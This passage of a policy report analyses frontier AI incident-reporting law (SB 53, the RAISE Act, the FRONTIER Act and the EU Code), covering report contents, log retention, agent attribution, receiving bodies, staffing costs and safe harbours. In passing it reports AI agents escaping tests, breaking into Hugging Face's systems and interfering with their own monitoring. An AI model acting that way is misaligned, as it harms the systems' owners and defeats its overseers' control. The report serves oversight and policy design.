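4. **Final report**, 60 days after the fix and no later than six months after the first notice, unless the receiving body grants more time.

The six-month limit is a judgement call, but it isn't harsh, since OpenAI gave its full account of the Hugging Face breach after 46 days. The main drawback of the first notice is that it takes someone away from containing the incident, so the form has to be very short.

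### What goes into a report

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require incident reports to include the same four items: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short and plain statement describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The list omits the model's name and the date the developer discovered the incident, even though California's deadline depends on the discovery date. An official who receives a report in June about an incident in March can't tell from these four items whether the report is late.

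The FRONTIER Act starts from almost the same list but lets the Under Secretary add to it by regulation, so the form could be improved without a new law. The table compares the state laws with three fuller lists.

| Information | SB 53 and RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice | Moran's bill | Sidhu and colleagues' template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model involved | No | Yes | Not listed | Yes, with its version |
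| Date of discovery | No | No | Yes, or an approximate period | Yes |
| Harm and who suffered it | No | Yes | Effects on public safety or national security | Yes |
| Causes | No | Yes, with root causes by the final report | Known or suspected | Suspected |
| Developer's response | No | Yes | In supplemental reports | No |

Reports under CSET's 2025 proposal and a framework from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, would need more analysis from the start. As Sidhu and colleagues describe them, CSET wants technical documents such as model cards, which summarise a model's abilities and limits, and a record of how often a harm occurs and whether it can be remedied. The OECD's 29 criteria focus on how people were using the system, how much autonomy it had and whether several systems interacted. They also distinguish direct causes from contributing factors, and misuse from human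 error and overreliance. Few developers could provide all this in three days, but most of it belongs in a final report.

Sidhu and colleagues' own template is more practical. The receiving body gives each incident a number that links later reports to the first. Reporters mark dates as known, estimated or unknown, so they don't have to guess or leave a blank. However, the template is for AI systems of every kind, and its list of harms has no entry for stolen weights or near misses. A developer reporting a model that escaped a test would have to tick "other".

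A first notice for frontier AI could therefore be shorter than the template and more specific. It would give a contact, the model and version, the dates of the incident and its discovery, and two or three sentences on what happened. It would also state whether the model or intruder still has access to anything, who may be affected, and whether the developer has stopped deleting the relevant records. The first few items take very little effort to supply, and an official can use the last three to decide whether to act that day.

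### Which records to keep

A final report can't explain a failure if the evidence is gone. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission wants providers to document relevant information continuously, because it may be scattered or overwritten by the time they notice an incident. Developers who sign the Code keep their incident documentation for at least five years. SB 53's reporting section doesn't require this. The law requires developers to keep unredacted versions of the policies and model reports they publish with redactions, but this duty doesn't cover logs.

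Investigators need the exact model version, because developers often update a model without changing its public name. Ideally the developer would keep a working copy so that investigators can try to reproduce the behaviour. They also need a timestamped log of the agent's instructions, its outputs, each tool it used and each outside system it contacted. Without a record of what the agent was allowed to do at the time, investigators can't easily tell whether it bypassed a restriction or its engineers had left that access open.

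Sidhu and colleagues would add a dated history of changes to the model, its safeguards and its access to tools, including who approved each deployment. They would store all these records so that any tampering is visible. This protection matters more than usual for AI agents because some of the incidents that developers must report involve a model interfering with its own monitoring. But the guidelines cover only models already in use. The Hugging Face agents were still being tested, so a statute should apply the same duties to training, testing and internal use.

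The events of 2026 give some idea of how long to keep logs. Anthropic found one hacking incident about seven months after it happened. If PJ Media's dates are right, it found the first visa applications after about 13 months, so a company that deleted its test logs after a year would have lost the evidence of them. Two years would be a reasonable minimum for test logs, which contain little customer data.

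Customer logs need different treatment because they can contain medical records, trade secrets and private conversations. A developer could keep them for a shorter time, replace names with codes and store the key separately. Once staff reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, the developer would freeze the relevant logs and could use the key to find the people affected. Codes give limited protection. Sidhu and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can sometimes identify people in supposedly anonymous data, which is a good reason to freeze only the relevant sessions and not everything the company holds.

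### Tying an agent to its operator

Hugging Face could not work out which model had attacked it. Tracing such an attack requires connecting the activity on the victim's network to a particular agent, and that agent to the person or company running it.

A developer can do part of this by giving every agent session a unique number. Its records would link that number to the model version, the customer account or employee that started the session, the task, and any passwords or other credentials the agent received. The agent could also present an identifier when it contacts an outside website, as a delivery van displays a company name and registration.

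An agent that has escaped its controls or is using a stolen password may not present the visible identifier. The developer's record of outgoing connections is more reliable in such cases, provided the agent can't alter it. A victim could send the developer the time and network address of an intrusion, and the developer could search the record for a match. A statute could require developers to answer these requests quickly, after checking that the sender owns the affected system.

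Sidhu and colleagues surveyed the public policies of eleven developers and found that only Microsoft's and NVIDIA's explicitly provide for downstream attribution, meaning ways to trace a model's activity or output after it leaves the company. The companies may do more than they publish. NVIDIA watermarks what its models generate, which would help to trace a fake picture but probably not an agent's login attempt.

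Record-keeping is hardest for models with downloadable weights, because once someone runs a copy on their own computers, the original developer has no logs of what it does. The duty to keep records then has to fall on the operator, at least for businesses that run agents at scale, though criminals will ignore it.

### Sending different details to different recipients

An incident report may contain a working attack on hospital software, or the prompts that got a model to explain how to make a pathogen. The laws differ in how strictly they protect such details. SB 53's rule limiting access to staff with a specific need to know covers reports related to internal use of models, so it may not cover an incident involving a released model. New York's rule has the same gap. The FRONTIER Act's version covers every incident report, but the bill also lets state attorneys general opt in to receive them.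 If all 50 opted in, at least 51 offices would hold each report.

California's officials must "strongly consider" the risks to security and trade secrets before they share a report, while New York's office may consider them but doesn't have to. Neither law requires officials to remove dangerous details first. Moran's bill is better because it extends its protections to any agency that receives the information, though those protections still depend on each agency's security.

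A safer approach is to divide the report into a main part that describes the event and a technical annex that contains anything a reader could use to repeat it. For the hospital break-in, each recipient would get what it needs:

- The receiving body gets the main report and a list of everything in the annex, with the reason for restricting each item.
- CISA gets the annex, because it can help to fix the software flaw. A biosecurity agency would take its place if the danger were a pathogen.
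- The hospital gets the times, network addresses and accounts involved, along with a list of the files the agent opened.
- Other developers get a description of the safeguard that failed and how to test for the same fault, without the company's name or the working attack.

For the most dangerous material, officials could read the annex at the developer's offices and leave the only copy there. The FRONTIER Act already lets developers restrict their auditors in this way, including by limiting copying and note-taking. This would be riskier for incident reports, because the company under scrutiny would hold the evidence. A statute should let the receiving body demand a copy and require the developer to preserve the annex unchanged in the meantime.

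Developers will be tempted to put embarrassing facts in the annex as well as dangerous ones. The list of restricted items lets the receiving body challenge these choices, as long as it has someone qualified to judge them. Some restrictions should also expire. Once hospitals have installed a fix for the software flaw, there is much less reason to hide it, and other developers can learn more from the full account.

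## Choosing and funding the body that receives reports

Incident reports are of little use unless someone competent reads them. The California governor's 2026–27 budget proposed two people for this work. In New York, reports will go to the state's financial regulator, and in the EU they go to the European Commission's AI Office. Under the FRONTIER Act, they would go to a new official in the Commerce Department, but the act provides no money for the position.

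Kolt and colleagues say a government recipient of reports needs information security, technical competence, the legal authority and resources to respond, and independence. Those four requirements are a reasonable test for all of these offices. Technical competence requires specialists in fields like biology as well as AI, and independence means treating every developer alike, including any with connections in government.

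Strength in one capacity doesn't make up for weakness in another. An office with excellent security and no engineers, for example, would protect its reports but have no one qualified to assess them.

### California's emergency office

California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) coordinates the state's response to fires, earthquakes and other disasters. The governor's budget gave it about $3 billion and 1,914 positions, mostly for grants and disaster work. Senate Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) shows that two of the positions and $618,000 a year were for SB 53. The same page lists a slightly larger proposal, for three positions and $668,000, to help cities and counties plan for household pets in evacuations.

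Legislators had expected to spend more on the office. The California Legislature's *SB 53 Senate Third Reading* (2025) estimates that the office's continuing costs could be in the low millions of dollars a year, depending on staffing. The governor's budget proposed a larger amount, $2.2 million and eight positions, for the state's Department of Justice, which enforces the law. That is four times as many positions for enforcing SB 53 as for reading the reports. The subcommittee left both proposals open in March.

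The two people reading AI reports at the office can probably borrow a hacking specialist from Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center, whose web page includes the office's reporting portal. The centre is a much larger operation. In 2023–24, Cal OES and three other agencies requested $28.7 million a year and 17 positions for it.

Cal OES got its AI expertise from outside the state government. The California Council on Science and Technology placed Michael Chen there as AI science advisor in June 2026, five months after SB 53 took effect (CCST, 2026). Chen had worked at METR, where he contributed to a catalogue of incidents in which AI agents went beyond what their operators intended, so he is about as well qualified as anyone. But his residency is temporary, and the state could lose its main AI expertise when it ends.

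Cal OES's weakest point is its legal authority. It can review reports and forward them, but only the Attorney General can sue a developer that fails to file one. SB 53 also gives Cal OES no broad power to write rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Before the bill passed, three business groups warned that Cal OES would need serious protection against criminals and foreign adversaries. The law exempts the reports from California's public records act, according to the text on Counsel Stack, but that exemption doesn't protect them from hackers.

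The receiving body's workload may soon grow. In September, Governor Newsom asked state agencies how to make companies report "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting recommendations, released on 18 November, would widen reporting, cut the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours and let state officials order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

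*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped tests and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. A wider rule would require reports on many of these. A shutdown power would give officials the authority they lack, but they would have to decide within hours whether a model was dangerous enough to stop, and two people can't do that reliably.

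### New York's financial regulator

New York's legislators first gave the job of receiving reports to the state's emergency services division, as California did. The amended RAISE Act moves it to a new office in the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which supervises banks and insurers. Michael Borgia, a lawyer quoted in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, expects the move to make a big difference to enforcement because DFS is among the most aggressive technology regulators in the country.

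DFS has regulated companies' cybersecurity for almost a decade. The new office can write rules, and could probably use them to ask for the model's name and the date of discovery, which the statute doesn't require in incident reports. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement about their ownership and contacts, and DFS can penalise them $1,000 a day for failing to file it or to correct false information. The Attorney General brings the larger cases over unreported incidents.

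DFS lacks experience with AI models. Vivek Mohan, another lawyer in the article, predicts that it will vigorously enforce clear duties such as filings and fees, but can't tell how it will handle vaguer ones, such as deciding whether a safety incident was reportable. The concern is fair, because a bank supervisor could get very good at catching late disclosure statements without learning how to judge whether an agent has escaped its developer's control.

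### Brussels, Washington or a new agency

The EU AI Office has the strongest legal position. It is part of the European Commission, which can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and impose fines. In 2025 the Commission said the office had more than 125 staff, though many of them fund research or promote the use of AI rather than work on safety. Combining these roles also affects the office's independence, since the Commission wants Europe's AI industry to grow.

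The proposed Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have a similar conflict, because one of the Commerce Department's main purposes is to promote American business. The July text of the FRONTIER Act gives the Under Secretary no fixed term and no power to demand documents. The Commerce Secretary, who appoints the Under Secretary, could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but the bill does not require the Secretary to act on an incident report. The Under Secretary would at least have expert colleagues, because the department already includes NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

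Congress could instead create a standalone agency with AI safety as its only purpose. It would have no industry to promote, and its director wouldn't have to compete for a cabinet secretary's attention with work such as weather forecasting or export licences. But it would start with no secure computers, no staff and no working relationship with the developers. Its independence would also be harder to guarantee than it used to be, because in June 2026 the Supreme Court ended the legal protections that kept presidents from removing the heads of independent agencies at will.

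International evidence suggests that setting up an institution is easier than giving it expertise. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries from public information and found that most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation. Fewer than 30 percent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The assessment measures what governments have announced, so the expertise gap may well be wider in practice.

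| Receiving body | Information security | Technical competence | Legal authority | Independence | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cal OES | Exempt from records requests; defences untested | One AI adviser, with a cyber centre nearby | Weak | Fairly good | General Fund; $618,000 proposed |
| New York's DFS office | Used to confidential bank data | Strong on hacking, unproven on AI | Strong | Fairly good | Large developers pay |
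| EU AI Office | Legal duty of confidentiality | Largest specialist staff | Strongest | Commission also promotes AI | EU budget |
| Under Secretary of Commerce | Need-to-know rule, but states can opt in to reports | Could draw on NIST | Weak; the Secretary holds the emergency power | Weak | Nothing appropriated |
| New standalone agency | Has to build it | Has to hire it | Whatever Congress grants | Single purpose, but the president can dismiss its head | Depends on the statute |

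New York's arrangement looks like the best starting point for another state, if the office hires its own AI engineers. At the federal level, the choice between the Commerce Department and a new agency matters less than whether Congress gives the office a budget and the power to ask questions.

### Whether the recipient should also regulate

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* distinguishes two purposes that most legislators will want to combine: learning from past failures and holding companies responsible for them. Wei and Heim find that systems with both purposes are rare, because the two usually call for opposite designs. For example, a regulator's power to fine companies would deter them from reporting voluntarily. Wei and Heim suggest that governments may need several systems, each with a single purpose.

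This objection is weaker for mandatory reports, because a developer has to file them whoever receives them, and a regulator can demand any details the developer left out. It matters a great deal for voluntary reports of near misses. No one has to tell DFS about an agent that the developer's own alarm stopped in time, and a cautious lawyer would advise against reporting it.

Having one agency receive reports and another enforce the law achieves little if reports can move freely between them. California appears to have separated these roles, since Cal OES receives reports and the Attorney General sues, but SB 53 lets Cal OES pass reports to appropriate state agencies. New York's act names its attorney general as a possible recipient.

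Aviation uses both designs. NASA, which cannot discipline pilots, collects voluntary reports for the industry. Wei and Heim note that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can discipline them, also runs at least eight voluntary programmes for pilots, mechanics, dispatchers and others. So a regulator can receive voluntary reports if people trust its promises about how it will use what they file. An AI office with no record of keeping such promises would do better to start with NASA's design.

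For frontier AI, developers could send mandatory reports to the regulator and voluntary ones to a body such as NIST's AI centre, which would pass on patterns without naming the company. Having two recipients need not lose information. Wei and Heim cite a study of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft, which estimated that 91 percent reached the FAA's reporting systems. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff filed 7 percent of the reports and added details to another 7 percent. For this to work with AI, both offices need to use the same incident numbers so that someone can combine their reports on the same incident.

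### Deciding which report to read first

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a thirteen-author report for the Carnegie Endowment, is the fullest guide to carrying out SB 53. It lists the sorting of incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. It recommends that the state trust developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and that public bodies then verify their claims. A small office can investigate only a few reports closely, so how it sorts them determines how much verification happens.

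Ranking reports by the harm done so far would be a mistake. It would put the Hugging Face breach near the bottom of the pile, below any report of a minor injury. A better order depends on what could still happen:

1. **The model or intruder may still have access to something.** An official calls the owner of the affected system the same day.
2. **Other developers' models may have the same fault.** A specialist studies the report within a week and drafts a warning.
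3. **The report conflicts with other information**, such as a victim's account or the developer's last risk summary. An official asks the developer to explain the difference.
4. **None of these applies.** Staff group the report with others that have the same cause, and count it.

A duty officer can apply the first rule in minutes if the developer states in its first notice what the model can still reach. The third rule takes longer to apply but may be the most valuable. If one office had received reports from both Hugging Face and OpenAI in July, it might have connected the break-in to OpenAI's agents before the companies shared what they knew with each other.

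### How many people the work takes

A rough estimate shows what size of office these duties require. The assumptions are guesses, and a drafter with better figures should replace them:

- There are ten frontier developers, six of them large. Each has four harmful incidents a year, which makes 40 reports.
- An official spends 20 hours on each report, including questions to the developer and later updates.
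- One report in four needs expert study, which takes another 120 hours.
- Each large developer sends four summaries of its internal-use risks a year, and each summary takes 25 hours to check.
- The public sends 400 messages a year, which take an hour each.
- A full-time employee works 1,600 hours a year after leave and training.

The 40 reports take 800 hours to handle, and expert study of ten of them takes another 1,200. The summaries take 600 hours and the public's messages take 400. The total is 3,000 hours, or the work of 1.9 full-time employees. California's two proposed positions would just cover this, as long as the two employees understood hacking, biology and AI training and there were no major incidents.

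A single large incident would make the plan unworkable. If a breach as large as Hugging Face's occupied five people for two months, it would take about 1,300 hours, roughly 40 percent of what two employees can work in a year.

Near misses change the result much more. The hospital study described earlier implies about 4.5 harmless incidents for each harmful one, while the upper estimate was 300. In the first scenario, developers report every near miss separately and the office treats it like any other report. In the second, each developer sends a quarterly count of near misses grouped by cause. The office spends 30 hours on each of the 40 counts and picks 20 near misses a year for expert study.

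| Reporting rule | Individual reports a year | Hours | Full-time staff | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful incidents only | 40 | 3,000 | 1.9 | $0.6 million |
| Every near miss, at 4.5 per harmful incident | 220 | 12,000 | 7.5 | $2.3 million |
| Every near miss, at 300 per harmful incident | 12,040 | 603,000 | 377 | $116 million |
| Near misses as quarterly counts | 40 | 6,600 | 4.1 | $1.3 million |

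The cost estimates are based on $309,000 per employee, half of the $618,000 California proposed for two. They leave out managers, lawyers and computer security, and the salaries may be too low to attract engineers whom developers would pay several times as much.

Quarterly counts keep the office small whichever ratio is right. Under the separate-report rule, the office could need 7.5 employees or 377 depending on the ratio, which nobody knows, so no legislature could budget for it responsibly. The counts also depend on developers grouping their own near misses honestly, so the estimate includes time to examine 20 of them.

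None of these figures includes staff to answer calls at night. Staffing one desk around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year, or 5.5 employees, which is more than the quarterly-count version needs for everything else. The desk and the quarterly-count version together would require about ten people and $3 million. This is a good reason to choose an emergency office like Cal OES, which already has to respond at any hour. New York could save most of the expense by paying its emergency services division to take urgent calls and contact a specialist at DFS.

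### What happens when the staff can't keep up

NIST has already struggled to keep up with another kind of report. It runs the National Vulnerability Database, which companies around the world use to decide which software flaws to fix first. NIST's analysts add a severity score and a list of affected products to each newly reported flaw. In February 2024 they fell far behind. NIST blamed the growing number of flaws and a change in support from other agencies. It hired a contractor that spring and hoped to clear the backlog by the end of September, but missed the target.

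In March 2025 NIST announced that it was again processing flaws about as fast as before the slowdown, but the backlog was still growing because submissions had risen 32 percent in 2024. An AI office's backlog could grow in the same way, even without a budget cut, if developers released more agents while its staff stayed the same size.

A backlog of AI incident reports would also be harder to notice than the one at NIST, because incident reports are confidential. Security companies could see the unprocessed entries in NIST's public database and complained loudly. A statute should require the receiving body to publish how many reports it has received, how many are unread and how long a report usually waits to be read. These totals would reveal nothing about any particular developer.

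### Who should pay

Under annual appropriation, legislators fund the office each year from general taxes. Developers have no direct control over the budget, but politicians do, and a governor or president who disliked the office's findings could cut off its funding without repealing the law that created it. The office could also lose funding after a year with few incidents, because legislators may think it has little to do even if its work prevented some.

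As introduced, the FRONTIER Act appropriates no money for its office, so the Commerce Department would have to take money from its other work or wait for Congress to pass a separate spending bill. Developers could be required to submit reports before the office had staff to read them.

Fees look safer, but a regulator may still need the legislature's approval to spend them. The vetoed SB 1047 would have created a Frontier Model Division in California's Department of Technology and let it charge fees. An early text, the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), put the money into a special fund that the division could spend only after the legislature appropriated it. Developers might have paid fees before the division could use them.

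Governments also borrow from special funds. California's Attorney General uses one such fund to enforce consumer protection law, including the Unfair Competition Law, under which he has sued OpenAI. According to the Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee, the fund lent the state's General Fund $130 million in 2024–25 and $150 million in 2025–26, with no mandatory repayment date. Its balance was expected to fall from $216 million to $1.9 million in two years.

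Charging a fee for each incident report would be the worst way to fund the office that receives reports, since it would penalize companies for reporting. Newsom's panel has proposed a surcharge on what AI companies pay their auditors to fund CalCompute, a planned public computing service. If a legislature funded incident reporting the same way, the office's income would fall whenever companies bought less auditing, which is when the state would most need to watch them.

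New York avoids both problems. Each large frontier developer pays a pro rata share of the new office's operating costs, however many incidents it reports, and DFS can recover unpaid assessments. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents but don't contribute. If six companies split the office's $3 million cost equally, each would pay $500,000, or 0.1 percent of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold.

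An office might go easy on the companies that fund it, but a compulsory assessment gives a developer much less influence than an auditor's client has, because the developer can't choose a different regulator or stop paying this one. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them, Jefferson Public Radio reports. Developers could still lobby the legislature to shrink the office's budget, and they could easily organise to do it because only a few companies would be paying.

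Capture through staff is probably the bigger risk. Few people understand frontier models well enough to judge an incident, and most jobs for them are at the developers. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its thirteen authors has moved to Cal OES and another to Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI. These moves are not improper, and a ban on hiring from the industry would leave a public office without experts. A narrower rule would bar staff from handling reports by a recent employer, and from joining a developer for a year after handling its reports.

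A drafter could adapt the formula that funds California's emergency phone system. The state takes the spending that legislators have authorised, divides it by the number of phone lines, and charges each line its share, which is currently 41 cents a month and capped at 80 cents. For an AI office, the state would divide the authorised budget among large developers in proportion to revenue, with a ceiling on the total. The statute should also forbid loans from the fund and let the office keep spending at last year's level if legislators fail to pass a new budget.

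Secure funding doesn't guarantee good work, as the phone system shows. In 2018 Cal OES, which runs the system, began asking for money to modernise it, expecting to finish by 2022 at a five-year cost of $132 million. It has spent $456.6 million since 2019 and now expects to finish in 2030. The pandemic caused some of the delay, but the state's Legislative Analyst found that nobody was overseeing the project closely either. An AI office with its own income would need an outside auditor to check every year or two whether its staff had read the reports and acted on the urgent ones.

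## Writing a safe harbour for those who report

A safe harbour is meant to reduce the fear of liability that discourages incident reporting. A developer that files a report gives officials a written account of its own failure, which anyone who later sues the company will want to obtain. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* notes that individuals and companies commonly name legal uncertainty and fear of liability among their main reasons for not reporting.

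A safe harbour is useful even when reporting is mandatory, because it is easier to compel a company to file a report than to be candid in it. The state laws require a short and plain statement, and a good lawyer can write one that is true but nearly useless. American companies also have no constitutional right against self-incrimination, so prosecutors can use a compelled report against the company that filed it unless a statute forbids this. A legislature that offers protection mostly gets more detail, faster reporting and voluntary reports of near misses in return.

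GovAI's September brief recommends piloting safe harbours to encourage candid, early reporting. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that shared safety information quickly loses its value if companies fear penalties or lawsuits for sharing it. The Forum has an obvious interest in this argument, since its members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. By contrast, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) treats liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour, as the backstop behind a developer's other duties. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because "safe harbour" can mean at least five different protections.

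### Five protections and who loses by each

Suppose that the developer in the earlier hospital example, in which an AI agent's break-in injured a patient, reports the incident on time.

| Protection | What it would stop | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality from public-records requests | A journalist getting the report from the agency | The public, and other hospitals that use the same agent |
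| Bar on using the report as evidence | The patient's lawyer reading the report to a jury | The patient and prosecutors, who have to prove the same facts another way |
| Reduced penalties | A full fine for safety rules the developer broke | Taxpayers, and competitors that paid to follow the rules |
| Immunity from regulatory sanction | Any fine or suspension by the regulator | Future victims, if developers take less care |
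| Immunity from civil suits | The patient suing over the injury | The patient, who bears the cost |

Confidentiality only stops an agency from releasing the report to the public. A court can still order the developer to produce its own copy, and the agency may be free to pass the report to a prosecutor.

An evidence bar can keep just the report itself out of court, or it can also exclude anything investigators found by following the report. The wider bar is much harder to apply. In 1990 a federal appeals court set aside Oliver North's convictions in the Iran–Contra affair because his immunised testimony to Congress might have influenced what other witnesses said. A developer protected by a wide bar could raise the same argument about every log and engineer its report mentions.

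Immunity from sanction needs to distinguish punishments, such as a fine for the hospital break-in, from corrective orders, such as cutting the agent's internet access to protect other hospitals. A drafter can waive some punishments for developers who report without limiting the regulator's power to issue corrective orders.

Immunity from civil suits also comes in two kinds, which people often confuse. The first blocks suits over the act of reporting, such as a customer's claim that the developer broke a confidentiality agreement by describing the customer's account to officials. This kind harms hardly anyone. The second blocks suits over the incident itself, so a patient injured in the incident could not sue over the injury.

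### How five existing laws protect reporters

Besides the environmental and financial models that Kolt and colleagues point to, aviation, cybersecurity and healthcare have useful texts.

| Model | Main protection | Deadline | Main exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Report unusable in enforcement; no fine or licence suspension | 10 days | Accidents, crimes, deliberate acts |
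| CIRCIA | Report exempt from records requests, barred as evidence and mostly off limits to regulators | 72 hours | Records made for other purposes; facts given only under subpoena |
| Patient Safety Act of 2005 | Safety analysis privileged and confidential | None | Medical records and other original records |
| Bank secrecy safe harbour | No liability for filing | Usually 30 days | The bank's own violations |
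| EPA audit policy | Punitive part of a fine cut by 75 or 100 percent | 21 days | Serious harm, repeat violations |

In the aviation system, NASA removes the names from the reports that pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics send it, and returns a dated slip to the sender. FAA regulations bar the agency from using the reports in enforcement actions, except reports of accidents and crimes, which NASA passes to the authorities with the names attached. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it can still record it. But it won't fine the pilot or suspend the licence if the pilot can use the slip to prove they reported it within 10 days, the violation was inadvertent and revealed no lack of competence, and the pilot has had no other violation in five years.

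Wei and Heim attribute the system's success partly to these guarantees and partly to the FAA's decision to involve the industry from the start. The waiver protects individuals, though. An airline that wants leniency has to use a separate, much less well-known FAA programme, which requires it to disclose a violation before the agency finds it and then fix the cause. That programme is a closer model for AI developers.

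CIRCIA was written for companies and has the most complete set of protections. A report is exempt from federal and state records requests. Nobody can use the report, or documents the company created solely to prepare it, as evidence or obtain them through discovery (the exchange of documents before a trial). Other records remain available to courts. A company can't be sued merely for filing a report. If it fails to report and CISA has to subpoena the information, CISA can pass what it learns to prosecutors and regulators.

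CIRCIA also bars regulators from taking action against a company using information they have only because of its report. This protection does not apply to a regulator that expressly lets companies meet its own reporting rules by filing with CISA. If a drafter copies CIRCIA's one-report agreements, a company will avoid filing a second report but may lose this protection against the regulator that signed the agreement.

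The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets hospitals send analyses of their errors to independent patient safety organisations. The analyses are privileged in nearly all court and disciplinary proceedings, with a narrow exception for evidence of crimes. A patient's chart is not privileged, even if the hospital includes a copy in the analysis.

The boundary has still caused years of litigation because many states require hospitals to keep or file some incident reports. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017), the Florida Supreme Court held that the federal privilege didn't cover records that state law required. An AI statute with both mandatory and voluntary reports could have the same problem, so it should specify which protection applies when one document is used for both.

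Banks must report suspicious activity, and the Bank Secrecy Act protects them from liability to the customers they report. It doesn't protect a bank from the government if the bank itself broke the law. The federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether a bank must act in good faith to be protected. This protection is a poor precedent for a developer reporting its own failure, because the bank is reporting someone else. It would suit a developer that reports a customer for trying to build a weapon with its model.

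The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) divides a fine into two parts, one that recovers what the company saved by breaking the rule and one that punishes the company. Since 1995 the agency has waived the punitive part for companies that find a violation through a systematic audit, disclose it promptly, correct it (generally within 60 days) and meet several other conditions. A company that meets all the conditions except the systematic audit gets a 75 percent reduction in the punitive part, and in both cases the EPA still collects what the company saved.

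One condition of the EPA's policy excludes violations that a company finds through monitoring the law already requires. If an AI statute required developers to monitor their agents and also copied this condition, its safe harbour would exclude most of the incidents it was meant to encourage developers to report.

None of these models stops an injured person from suing over the injury. A developer that asks for protection from such lawsuits is asking for more than pilots, hospitals or banks get for reporting.

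### What the AI laws and bills protect

SB 53 and the RAISE Act protect reporting companies only through confidentiality. Both exempt incident reports from state records requests, according to the texts from Counsel Stack and IRMI, but neither restricts what officials can do with a report. New York's office must consider sending the report to the attorney general, who can seek fines. The RAISE Act creates no right for private parties to sue over violations of the act, but it leaves their other legal remedies in place. An injured person could therefore still sue for negligence and ask for the report in discovery.

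Even the confidentiality has a gap, because each exemption covers reports that a developer submits to the state's receiving body, while the 24-hour notice of an imminent danger can go to the police or another authority instead. Neither exemption mentions that notice. Other exemptions, such as those for police investigations, may apply, but protection for a developer's most urgent report should be at least as certain as for its other reports.

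The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the House of Representatives, protects those who report even less. It has a need-to-know rule for officials but does not expressly exempt incident reports from the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). The Commerce Department could probably withhold most of a report as confidential business information, but it might have to defend that decision for each request. State attorneys general who opt in to receive reports can also sue under the same section.

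The bill's strong protections go to the licensed organisations that assess the largest developers. These assessors' reports are exempt from FOIA, and the assessors are immune from suits over a catastrophe caused by a model they assessed, unless a victim proves by clear and convincing evidence that their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. An assessor that carelessly approved a dangerous model would therefore have far more protection than the developer that promptly reported the danger.

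The FOIA exemption for assessments may also have a technical fault. Since 2009, any new statute that exempts records under FOIA's third exemption has had to cite the paragraph containing that exemption. The FRONTIER Act cites only the section as a whole, while Moran's bill, also before the U.S. House of Representatives, cites the right paragraph.

Moran's bill has the fullest safe harbour of the four texts, and much of its wording resembles CIRCIA's. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that filed it in a civil, criminal or administrative case. No government could use the information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it. Officials could still use the information to deal with a danger to the public or to enforce the reporting duty.

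| Protection for the reporting developer | SB 53 | RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act | Moran's bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption from records requests | Yes | Yes | Not expressly | Yes, federal and state |
| Bar on use as evidence | No | No | No | Yes |
| Reduced penalties for reporting | No | No | No | Only as part of a general "good faith" factor |
| Bar on regulatory sanctions | No | No | No | Yes, if based on the report |
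| Immunity from victims' suits | No | No | No | No |

Moran's version has two weaknesses. First, it has no exclusion for late reports or reckless conduct. A developer that hid an incident for a year and then filed would face a fine for lateness, but nobody could use the report to prove anything else. Second, the bill preserves liability only where someone can establish it from information "obtained independently of the report". If Commerce warns a hospital and the hospital then searches its own logs, the developer could argue that the logs are not independent. A court might reject that argument, but the hospital would still have to pay lawyers to contest it.

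A state can't easily copy the federal models. California could stop its own agencies and courts from using a report, but it couldn't bind a federal prosecutor or a regulator in Brussels, and courts in other states might not follow its rule. The protection could also fail when a state shares the report, as both SB 53 and the RAISE Act allow. A state statute can reduce this problem by requiring each recipient to agree to the same limits before it gets the report. A complete bar on using reports as evidence probably has to come from Congress.

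### Whether protection produces more reports

In 2001 Denmark's parliament required aviation staff to report certain safety events, and in return promised confidentiality and freedom from punishment to anyone who reported within 72 hours. The promise did not cover accidents, sabotage or errors caused by drink or drugs. Nørbjerg's *The Creation of an Aviation Safety Reporting Culture in Danish Air Traffic Control* (2003) reports that the air traffic control company received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before.

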